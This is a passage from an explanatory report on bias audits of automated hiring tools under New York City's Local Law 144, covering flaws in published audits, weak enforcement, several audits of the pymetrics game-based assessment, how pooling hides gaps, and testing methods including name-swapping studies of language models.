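Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They knew of no public register kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, job descriptions and privacy policies, as well as auditors' websites, where one audit often led them to several more. Some employers and auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers began to archive what they found, but one report disappeared before they had saved it properly.

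The final sample had 44 reports, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. The reports came from 31 employers and vendors and named 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting each produced about a fifth of the reports. The researchers could find audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law, since some may not use a covered tool for jobs in New York.

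Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues also counted the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, and 23% of those sets had a ratio below 0.8. No comparison by sex alone had a ratio that low. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white group's. The pattern in the other low-ratio sets was less clear.

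The 53% is compatible with an earlier finding that seems to point the other way. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) collected 13 audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. If 4% of all ratios are below 0.8 and they are scattered at random, an audit with 23 ratios has about a 60% chance of containing at least one. So about half the tools can have a low ratio even when nearly all ratios are above 0.8, and one low ratio doesn't mean that a tool treats a group badly across the board. To tell a serious gap from a chance result in a small group, a reader needs the number of people behind each ratio.

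Even the ratios are not always comparable. The rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI Consulting's audits of HireVue tools. Because of how DCI combined the data, the comparison group in these audits did not always have the highest rate.

Gerchick and colleagues also found identical figures in audits that different employers had posted. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all appear to have published some results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. Pooled data, which the rules allow, may explain this. But an applicant who reads the audit on JetBlue's website can't tell how much of it is about JetBlue. For 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't tell which job the employer used the tool for.

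### The applicants whose sex or race is unknown

Many applicants don't answer questions about their sex or race, and auditors have to leave those applicants out of the rates. DCWP doesn't allow auditors to infer the answers with software. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for well over half.

Suppose 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women pass, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 people don't give their sex, and 20 of them pass. The table shows how the impact ratio depends on the sex of these 100 people.

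| The 100 unknown applicants | Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| 50 men and 50 women, 10 of each passed | 44% | 40% | 0.91 |
| 50 men and 50 women, only men passed | 48% | 36% | 0.75 |
| All women | 50% | 37% | 0.73 |
| All men | 40% | 45% | 1.13 |

It is unlikely that all 100 would be women. But the third row shows that the ratio can fall below 0.8 even if equal numbers of men and women skip the question, as long as the women who skip it do worse than the men who skip it.

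Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible ratios for every audit that gave the number of unknown applicants. They assumed that all these applicants belonged to the group in question and, for the lowest ratio, that none had passed. In the example, that would give women a pass rate of 90 out of 300 and a ratio of 0.60. Under these assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Dividing the unknown applicants among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else lowers the figure to 28%.

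Both percentages come from lower bounds, so neither is an estimate of how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. They show how little an audit can rule out when many people are missing from it. Auditors could narrow the range by also reporting how many of the unknown applicants passed, as the researchers recommend. In the example, this would raise the lowest possible ratio from 0.60 to 0.73.

Dropout is a separate problem because people who don't finish the assessment may never get a score or a result. According to ORCAA, HireVue's historical data suggested that some groups were more likely than others to quit after starting. HireVue had no data on people who dropped out before starting.

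### Invented applicants

The rules let an auditor use test data if an employer doesn't have enough real results for a "statistically significant bias audit". DCWP has not defined statistical significance for this purpose or set any requirements for the test data, "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". The summary only has to explain why the auditor used such data and where they came from.

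About 16% of the 44 reports used test data, 75% used historical data, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the type in the rest. One audit scored fake applicants with a random-number function in Python. With enough fake applicants, random scores will give every group nearly the same scoring rate, whatever the real tool does. In another audit, of a HackerRank image analysis tool, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group.

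Test data can be useful if they come from running the real tool. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or ask a varied group of volunteers to take the assessment. These tests would measure how the tool behaves, though not how the employer's own applicants fare.

### What vendors and auditors claim about the results

The law doesn't require auditors to say whether a tool passes, but some do. BABL AI reports whether a tool "passed" various standards. It did so in its two audits of Eightfold's matching model, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which BABL AI said a tool had failed. That may partly be because a vendor with a bad result can fix or withdraw the tool before any employer has to post an audit of it.

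Warden AI, another auditor, used a dashboard with green, yellow and red labels for a tool from the vendor Beamery. Every result was green, and the audit used only test data. A third vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

Even with complete data, an impact ratio shows only that the tested groups passed at similar rates at the tested cut-off, which isn't enough to support a claim that broad.

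### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

An employer needs an audit only if its tool meets the city's definition, and the employer decides whether it does. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company whose recruiters look at the fit score alongside a CV can say that the score is one of several factors. An outsider would have to watch the recruiters work to check that claim.

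In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, the research institute Data & Society objected that the draft rules defined automated hiring tools too narrowly, because the law itself covered any tool that substantially assisted human judgement.

The definition is also limited to models in which a computer chose at least some of the inputs, weights or other settings to improve accuracy. In Test Partnership's job fit score, described earlier, the employer picks the traits and the software averages them. AssessFirst's psychologists used job descriptions to choose the scales for their three job models. Models like these seem to fall outside the definition, even though their weights and cut-offs can create the same gaps as those an algorithm chooses.

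Wright and colleagues found only 13 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about a tool. They couldn't treat the absence of an audit as a violation, because the employer might have decided in good faith that the law didn't apply. They call this "null compliance". The most cautious employers and those with good results are probably over-represented among those that publish, so the published audits are a poor guide to how hiring tools in New York generally treat people.

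Groves and colleagues, whose research Gerchick and colleagues summarise, interviewed firms that carry out these audits. The auditors had trouble getting the data they felt they needed. They also worried that bad actors could use the room for interpretation to pick favourable data or follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. Groves and colleagues also analysed public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying had helped shape the definition of a covered tool and the decision to leave out characteristics such as age, disability and pregnancy.

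### The case for these audits

The best argument for auditing a hiring algorithm, even imperfectly, is that it can be audited. ORCAA points out that HireVue had documented models and procedures to check, which is harder when hiring depends on individual recruiters' judgement. It also gives HireVue credit for commissioning an audit when no law required one and most companies had none. Vendors that expect bad publicity whenever an auditor lists their problems have a reason to avoid audits or to hire auditors who ask easier questions.

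Local Law 144 has also made a lot of information public. When Raghavan and colleagues studied vendors in 2019, they had only marketing websites to work from. Five years later, Gerchick and colleagues could assemble a dataset of selection rates and impact ratios. They could also identify many of the flaws in the audits, because the rules required auditors to disclose the source of their data and the number of applicants whose demographics were unknown.

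The required calculations are also cheap and familiar. DCWP based them on the federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, so employers that already monitor adverse impact know how to do them. The city describes them as a minimum, and auditors are free to add more cut-offs, results for each job or tests by age. But nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed reported only the groups that the law required. Extra tests raise the price of an audit and may produce results that the client would rather not publish.

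### Weak enforcement, and a tougher agency in 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that operators told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits.

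DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so these failures left it with little to investigate. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of companies with published audits, and DCWP took the 32 names from those lists. Its sample therefore included employers that had made some effort to comply and left out those that had published nothing.

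DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more help from the city's technology office. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. An applicant who never learns that an algorithm scored her can't complain about it, so enforcement that relies on complaints will probably keep missing employers that give no notice.

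The agency has since taken a more aggressive approach to enforcement. Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026, and the city has given DCWP more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities, along with pricing and subscriptions, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper. The fines could push more employers to publish audits, but an employer can still comply with a pooled audit that tests only the median.

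## What happened when one vendor's tool was audited in several ways?

Several teams have tested the vendor pymetrics' product since 2020. Their results are easier to compare than audits of different tools, which may disagree because the tools differ or because the auditors measured different things. Most of the teams reported that the product treats racial groups much alike. But in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten of the job positions they could test.

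Harver, another assessment vendor, bought pymetrics in August 2022. Harver's announcement, *One Team. One Mission*, called pymetrics "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". Harver now sells the product as its Soft Skills Platform.

### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 short online games, or 16 if the employer adds some that test numerical and logical reasoning. The 12 core games measure things like willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and planning, and applicants can't win or lose them. The software turns the way a person plays into a list of numbers, which had 64 entries in the version that outside auditors saw in 2020.

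*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how pymetrics built a model for each job. The employer chose some of its best current employees in that job, usually 50 to 100, to play the games. For comparison, pymetrics took past players from its database who were meant to resemble likely applicants. It then used an algorithm called a support vector machine to find the boundary that best separated the two groups. Applicants got a high score if they played like the employees.

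The algorithm was trained to distinguish the employer's chosen staff from past players in general, and its training data included no group of employees who had done the job badly. It therefore learned who resembled the chosen staff, which is only indirect evidence of who would do the job well.

Before releasing a model, pymetrics checked it on a third set of people, typically more than 10,000 past players who had given their sex and race, with equal proportions from each group. The company searched for a combination of game measurements that predicted well and satisfied the four-fifths rule on this set. If it found none, it didn't release a model.

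The pymetrics software converted applicants' scores to percentiles. By default, applicants below the 50th percentile got "not recommended", those from the 50th to the 70th got "recommended", and those above the 70th got "highly recommended". Employers could change these cut-offs. If someone applied within 330 days for another job that used pymetrics, the software reused their stored results for the common games instead of having them play again.

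Pymetrics feeds game measurements directly into a model for a particular job, so any audit of its pass rates tests the recommendation step. This avoids the problem of a report that covers only the questionnaires, but auditors still had to choose whose results to test and whether to analyze each job separately.

### The 2020 audit of the code

Researchers at Northeastern University examined whether pymetrics built its models the way it said it did. They wrote two accounts of their audit. The first, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, is the work of the auditors alone, as Wilson points out in *Algorithm Audits*. The later conference paper has four pymetrics employees as co-authors, though it says that they didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results.

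The auditors read the source code and confirmed that it calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups. The models did not use sex or race as inputs. The auditors also tried to make the system produce a biased model, for example by making up data for a group of employees with far too many White men. Each time, the software either failed to produce a model or produced one that satisfied the four-fifths rule.

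Nothing in the code prevented a careless data scientist from releasing a model without checking it. To guard against this, pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought this was reasonable protection.

The auditors looked hardest at missing data. If a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Black players tended to have more gaps, so the software filled in more of their values. The auditors compared seven ways of filling gaps, and the median was the worst at reproducing real values. But when they repeated the fairness check on one client's model with better gap-filling methods, the results barely changed. That model satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

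Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, and their evidence supports this within the audit's scope. They had agreed in advance not to question the use of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. As computer scientists, they didn't try to judge whether the games measured anything relevant to a job. They also left out models pymetrics had heavily customised for a client, and the yearly checks it said it ran on models already in use.

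Their main doubt was about the test set. It contained only people who had chosen to answer a survey about their sex and race, and who had previously applied to, or worked for, the kinds of companies that used pymetrics. Using data on about 40,000 people from four clients, pymetrics had found practically no relationship between people's demographics and whether they answered the survey. It is harder to rule out a problem with relying on past players, because the next employer's applicants may be quite unlike them.

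### The company's own analysis of real applicants

In 2023, researchers at pymetrics published results for about 400,000 real applicants, who had been scored by 60 models that the company built for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, both compared with White applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men. Applicants who had asked for games adapted for colour-blindness, dyslexia or ADHD had average ratios of 1.00 or more compared with those who hadn't.

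They concluded that a model built to reduce adverse impact does reduce it, but their figures suggest that some models had ratios below 0.8. Across 52 models, the ratios for Black applicants had a standard deviation of 0.10. If these ratios followed a bell curve, 0.8 would be 1.3 standard deviations below the average, and about five of the 52 models would be below it. This is a rough estimate, because the average gives more weight to models with many Black applicants and the real distribution may be lopsided. The researchers published averages for all the models and for broad types of job, so readers can't check which models, if any, were below 0.8.

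### Two audits for New York City

BABL AI audits the product every year for New York City's Local Law 144. In the 2023 and 2025 audits, the vendor ran the calculations. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed staff, and gave a "PASS" for the impact ratios and the vendor's governance and risk assessment.

BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) combines results across all jobs for people whom pymetrics scored in 2022 for employers with a presence in New York. It excludes 200,486 applicants whose sex and race were unknown. Among the larger racial groups, Black applicants had the lowest impact ratio (0.915), followed by Asian applicants (0.917).

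The published tables contain two apparent errors. One table lists 197,821 men, but the men in the table that combines sex and race add up to 237,416. Someone probably swapped the labels for men and women, because women have the higher pass rate in nearly every racial group but the lower pass rate overall.

The second error affects the ratios for race. 57.4% of White men and 59.8% of White women passed, yet the rate for all White applicants is 55.4%. That could be right only if almost none of the 8,286 White applicants in neither group had passed. The same pattern appears for Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants, so the company probably included people in neither group when it counted applicants but forgot to include them when it counted passes. Recalculating the rates from the men and women alone gives a ratio of 0.94 for Black applicants and 0.89 for Asian applicants. Both are still well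 above 0.8, but BABL AI had aimed to obtain reasonable assurance that the results contained no material misstatement.

The audit dated July 2025 covers applicants from 2024. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* reprints it with an introduction for employers. This time the totals agree with each other. Black applicants had the highest pass rate of the larger racial groups, 59.0%, and Asian applicants had the lowest, 53.9%, which gives a ratio of 0.914. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's was 0.99.

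The calculations left out 317,513 people whose race was unknown, two-thirds of everyone scored. They covered only the default cut-off for "recommended", the 50th percentile, and not the "highly recommended" tier. If scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the pass rates for Asian and Black applicants imply a d of about 0.13. At a cut-off that only 30% of Black applicants pass, the ratio of the Black pass rate to the Asian pass rate would then be about 0.86. As in 2023, the audit did not cover age or disability.

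BABL AI stated that it did not certify the model as "bias-free", but the vendor tells employers in its introduction to the audit that the findings ensure that "our tools are fair and unbiased".

Paramount posted the 2023 audit on its website, and Standard Chartered posted the 2025 audit on its own. Neither audit includes results for the company that posted it.

### Testing 1,746 positions separately

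Bommasani and colleagues obtained the company's records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people, covering December 2018 to December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, many of them very large. On average, the models recommended 58% of the applicants for a position. The company could remove confidential information from the paper, but it had no right to edit or block the research.

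When the researchers pooled all the positions, they got much the same result as the earlier audits. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for White applicants.

They then looked at each position separately, as the US guidelines do. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if its impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because this involved hundreds of tests, they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had given their race, which left fewer than 900 positions for any one group.

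| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The 25.9% figure is a share of applications. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, gives it as a share of Black applicants, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 positions.

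These positions received a quarter of Black people's applications even though they were only a tenth of the positions tested. One reason is that some positions were much more popular than others. Another is that a gap is easier to detect when many people apply. For example, if 150 of 300 White applicants pass and only 30 Black people apply, the gap is statistically significant only if nine or fewer of them pass. The researchers may therefore have missed real gaps at positions with fewer applicants.

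The detected gaps were large. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for the 82 positions at the same rate as the most successful racial group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have led to a recommendation, an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the corresponding figures are 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points.

Before correction, the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants for 31% of the computing and mathematical positions, compared with 8% of the sales positions. Gaps between men and women were much rarer. After correction, the tool had an adverse impact on women for 17 positions and on men for one.

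Black women faced adverse impact in 8.5% of the positions tested, and those positions received 44% of Black women's applications. But they were compared with whichever combination of race and sex did best at each position, and with many groups, the highest rate may be partly due to chance. The same problem affects the main results to a lesser extent, because the z-test assumes that the researchers chose the comparison group before seeing the data. This problem is unlikely to explain average gaps of 25 points or more.

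Sarah Bana, a co-author of the study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the amount of bias surprised her because she had expected the company's algorithms to be an example of best practice. Fortune (2026) called the research the most comprehensive independent study of AI hiring algorithms.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose an employer uses the software for two jobs, and Black and White applicants get these results:

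| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 210 of 300 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 1.17 |
| Both jobs | 240 of 400 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.09 |

The ratio for job 1 is far below 0.8, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance (z = 2.9). But an auditor who combines the two jobs would find that Black applicants did slightly better than White applicants.

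Part of the reason is that job 2 favours Black applicants. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives a similar example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The other part is that job 2 is easier to pass and most of the Black applicants applied for it. This can hide a gap even if no job favours Black applicants. Suppose 70 White applicants pass for job 2 instead of 60, so that both groups pass at 70%. The pooled rate is then 60% for both groups, even though the gap in job 1 remains.

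Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose a tool passes 30% of each group for one job and 70% of each group for another. If 300 Black and 100 White people apply for the first job, and 100 Black and 300 White people apply for the second, the pooled pass rates are 40% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants. The ratio is 0.67, although the two groups pass at the same rate within each job.

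In an interview with Dunham, Bana described a model that favours a group for some jobs and disfavours it for others, and said this was "roughly the pattern we found". The published figures suggest that cancelling between jobs is only part of the explanation, because only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants.

Dilution probably mattered more. The 82 positions received about 26% of Black people's applications, so an average gap of 29 points there lowers the pooled Black rate by only about 7.5 points. Without that gap, the pooled Black rate would have been about 60%, slightly higher than the White rate. The 82 positions can therefore account for the whole pooled gap, and pooling them with hundreds of others turned some very large differences into a ratio of 0.90.

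### Applicants whom every model rejects

Bommasani and colleagues also examined what happens to people who apply to several employers that use the same vendor. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each application had an independent 42% chance of rejection, the average rate in the data, these figures would be about 3% and less than 0.02%. The researchers repeated this comparison more carefully, using the actual rejection rate at each position, and again found more people with no recommendations than chance would produce.

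The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because just 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

The correlation between different employers' rejections is unsurprising, because the software reuses a person's game results for most of a year and many models may reward similar ways of playing. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant rejected by one would be rejected by the other. But few people applied to two employers that shared a model, so this explains little of the overall correlation.

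For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants who heard back from no company was about what would be expected by chance. Among those with two applications, 58.2% got no reply from either, compared with an expected 57.7%. The researchers suggest that the extra rejections may therefore be specific to having one vendor assess everyone.

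The economists designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the comparison. Some real applicants would do badly with ten separate employers even if each employer judged them accurately. Without data on job performance, nobody can tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Applying more widely would have helped the applicants. When the company scored 939 of them on 495 of its models, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of those models.

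### How all the audits can be accurate

The audits asked about different people and combined them in different ways.

| Audit | Whose results | How the auditor grouped them | Result for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2020 | Past players, with equal proportions from each group | Each model before release | The code required a ratio of at least 0.8 |
| The company's researchers, 2023 | Applicants in 2019 and 2020 | Average of 52 models | 0.93 |
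| BABL AI, 2023 | Applicants in 2022 | All jobs together | 0.915, or 0.94 when recalculated |
| BABL AI, 2025, reprinted by pymetrics | Applicants in 2024 | All jobs together | 1.00, the highest rate of the larger groups |
| Bommasani and colleagues, 2026 | Applicants from December 2018 to December 2022 | Each position | Adverse impact at 82 of 772 positions |

The 2020 audit tested each model separately, so pooling can't explain why its results differ from those of the 2026 study. The relevant difference is between the people pymetrics tested a model on and the people who later applied for the job.

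Suppose a model for a trading job rewards quick decisions. In the test set of past players, 50% of White players and 45% of Black players pass, a ratio of 0.90, so pymetrics releases the model. The employer then finds most of its White applicants through a university trading club, whose members are used to deciding quickly, and 65% of them pass. Its Black applicants come mainly from a general job board, and 45% of them pass. The ratio falls to 0.69, even though the model is the same and was tested correctly.

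In the 2026 data, 555 models served 1,746 positions, so the same model could satisfy the four-fifths rule at one employer and fail it at another.

The pymetrics models may also have looked a little fairer than they were, because the company used the same test set to guide its search for models and to approve the result. If a company tries many combinations of measurements and keeps one that looks fair on a particular set of people, some of that apparent fairness will be luck. The effect is probably small here because the set included more than 10,000 people.

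Pymetrics said it kept checking models on real applicants and withdrew and replaced any that failed. Wilson and colleagues considered this a reasonable safeguard but did not audit it. Some of the 82 positions may have used models that the company later withdrew because of these checks. The 2026 study doesn't report how long each model stayed in use, so it can't show how well the checks worked.

### Limits of the 2026 study

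About 60% of the applicants had no race on record. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated total adverse impact, because they couldn't count affected people who hadn't given their race or positions where too few people had. That reasoning is fair for the number of affected applications, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since positions with good data may differ from the rest.

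In 2020, pymetrics told the Northeastern auditors that more than 75% of players answered its demographic survey, which seems inconsistent with 60% of the demographic data being missing. The discrepancy may be partly because employers decide whether pymetrics can ask. If many employers refused, data would be missing for whole companies as well as for individuals who preferred not to answer.

The applicants also came from many countries. Only 16% were recorded as living in the United States, more than half had no country on record, and the most common city was London. The study applied the US four-fifths rule to all of them. A ratio below 0.8 at a British bank isn't a breach of US law, and when a position has applicants from several countries, its results may reflect differences between countries as well as between racial groups.

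Like the 2020 audit, the study has no data on whether the models predict job performance. The company's own researchers tested how well a model built on 80% of an employer's chosen staff could pick out the other 20%, but this only shows that those employees play alike. An employer might be able to justify using a model with a large gap if it predicted performance very well and no fairer alternative existed, but even a small gap would be hard to defend if the model predicted nothing. The study's data also end at the recommendation. It treats "not recommended" as a likely rejection, which is plausible when a position attracts 2,400 applications on average, but some employers may have interviewed people from that group.

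Other researchers can't easily check the analysis. The agreement with pymetrics barred the university from sharing the data and required it to delete them within a day of the agreement's end on 31 December 2025. The paper doesn't name the employers or the 82 positions, so applicants can't tell whether they applied for one.

The agreement also allowed the company to start fixing any problems before publication and to have those efforts recorded in the paper, but the paper records none. Harver's most detailed public evidence on the current product is the July 2025 audit, which came out before the study and so isn't a response to it.

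Black applicants went from the lowest pass rate of the larger racial groups in 2022 to the highest in that audit, which suggests that something changed. Harver may have improved its models, or the mix of applicants and employers may have been different. A pooled ratio can't show which, or whether some positions still have large gaps. For the 2024 tests, Harver had to compare each applicant's score with the cut-off on the model for their job, so it already had most of what it needed to calculate a ratio for every model with enough applicants.

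## How can the recommendation step and its use be tested?

An auditor can test a recommendation algorithm in four ways, and the same algorithm can do well on one test and badly on another. The simplest is to calculate a ratio at every cut-off as well as for every model, which Harver could do with the records behind its audit. The other three are to run one set of answers through many job models, to change a demographic detail in an application and score it again, and to follow each group from the invitation to the final decision.

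### Comparing outcomes at every cut-off and tier

For this test, an auditor needs each applicant's fit score, demographic group and job, but not the algorithm. The auditor moves the cut-off from the lowest score to the highest and calculates the impact ratio, with a confidence interval, at each point, including the boundaries of the tiers that recruiters see. Because a tool can pass at one cut-off and fail at another, the full set of ratios is more useful than any single one.

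Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tried three cut-offs on 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. As far as they knew, the district didn't use an algorithm, so they built one with GPT-3.5, a large language model (AI software that reads and writes text). They gave it each applicant's résumé and a transcript of their recorded interview, and asked it for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

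If only applicants with a 5 went through, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants, and women did better than men. At a cut-off of 4, White applicants did better, and men and women were nearly equal. At a cut-off of 3, there was hardly any gap. The estimates at the higher cut-offs were imprecise even with 801 people, and a vendor will often have far fewer applicants in the top tier for a single job.

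Comparing outcomes can't show what caused a gap. The White applicants with a 4 may have had more teaching experience, or GPT-3.5 may have favoured their names. The results also hold only for the people who applied.

### Running the same answers through many models

An auditor can separate the effect of a model from the effect of who applied by scoring the same people with every model. If one model then recommends women at 0.95 times the men's rate and another at 0.70 times, the difference must come from the models. Pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 models in this way for Bommasani and colleagues, who used the results to study repeated rejection, not group gaps.

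The auditor should draw equal numbers from each group. A random sample of 1,000 pymetrics applicants would include only about 36 people recorded as Black and 142 recorded as White. If a model passed 40% of the Black applicants and 50% of the White applicants, the gap would be far from statistically significant (z is about 1.1). With 500 people from each group, the same gap would be significant (z is about 3.2).

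Normally only the vendor has both the stored answers and the models, so an outside auditor has to work inside the vendor's systems or trust the vendor to hand over all the scores. The vendor can run the test with little effort because nobody has to retake the assessment.

A vendor can test models that no employer has used yet. It could generate 1,000 random combinations of traits, weights and cut-offs, find those with the lowest ratios, and warn employers who choose similar ones. If AI generates the model from a job advert, as it can at AssessFirst, the vendor could submit ten wordings of the same advert and check how much the ratio changes.

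A rerun can't replace data on real applicants. Most people in the sample never applied for most of the jobs, and a different mix of applicants can change a model's ratio, as in the trading club example.

### Changing only a demographic signal

Economists have long tested human recruiters by sending them pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. An auditor can test an algorithm the same way by submitting the same résumé under two names, such as Emily Clark and Daniel Clark, and comparing the scores.

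Testing the recommendation step takes very little access. Privacy International (2026) tested commercial recruitment tools by applying to its own job listings and reading the scores as the employer. It planned to submit the same CV to the same listing several times. Any name-swapping test should do this too, because if identical CVs get scores that differ by five points, a five-point gap between CVs that differ only in the name, Emily or Daniel, is weak evidence that the name affected the score.

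For a tool that ranks candidates, the auditor keeps everyone else on the list the same and checks how far the altered candidate moves. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) recommends also measuring how much the top of the list changes. An average shift in rank mostly reflects changes among low-ranked candidates, which have little practical effect. If a recruiter reads only the first 20 names, a drop from 18th to 22nd matters more than a drop from 150th to 180th.

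Swapping applicants' names can't reveal bias in assessments based on games or questionnaires. When Ana rates "I plan my week in advance" and plays a memory game, the algorithm receives her ratings and game results but not her name. If an auditor changed her name to Daniel, her fit score would stay the same. The pymetrics models didn't use race as an input, so they would have passed this test even at the 82 positions where they had an adverse impact on Black applicants.

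Those gaps arise because the groups' answers or game results differ on average. To test for them by swapping, the auditor would have to replace Ana's answers with the ones she would have given as a man, which nobody knows.

Auditors can swap the names and pronouns in a résumé or interview transcript, because the algorithm reads them. But the rest of the text can also reveal a person's demographic group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications, the impact ratios changed little. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

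Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes changing every input that someone has labelled as a stand-in for a protected group, then rescoring each person. This takes two queries per decision and identifies the people whose result changes. Barach tested it on census income data and criminal risk scores, not hiring data. Correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially but not to 0.8, because inputs labelled as merit were also related to group membership. The labels would be hard to decide for a personality questionnaire, since assertiveness could be a job requirement, a stand-in for sex, or both.

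### Swapping names with language models

Gaebler and colleagues also made eight versions of each teaching application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White candidates, though the gaps were smaller for Mistral's models. The pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-3.5 or told it to follow the EEOC's guidelines.

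GPT-3.5 favoured Black candidates when only the names and similar details changed, but real White applicants did better at a cut-off of 4. Both results can be right because swapping these details holds qualifications fixed, while real applicants' qualifications can differ. An auditor who only swapped these details would have had no reason to look for the gap between real applicants.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on real entry-level job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and decided whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured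 men by 1.9 points. Of the 12 later models tested for a gender gap, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

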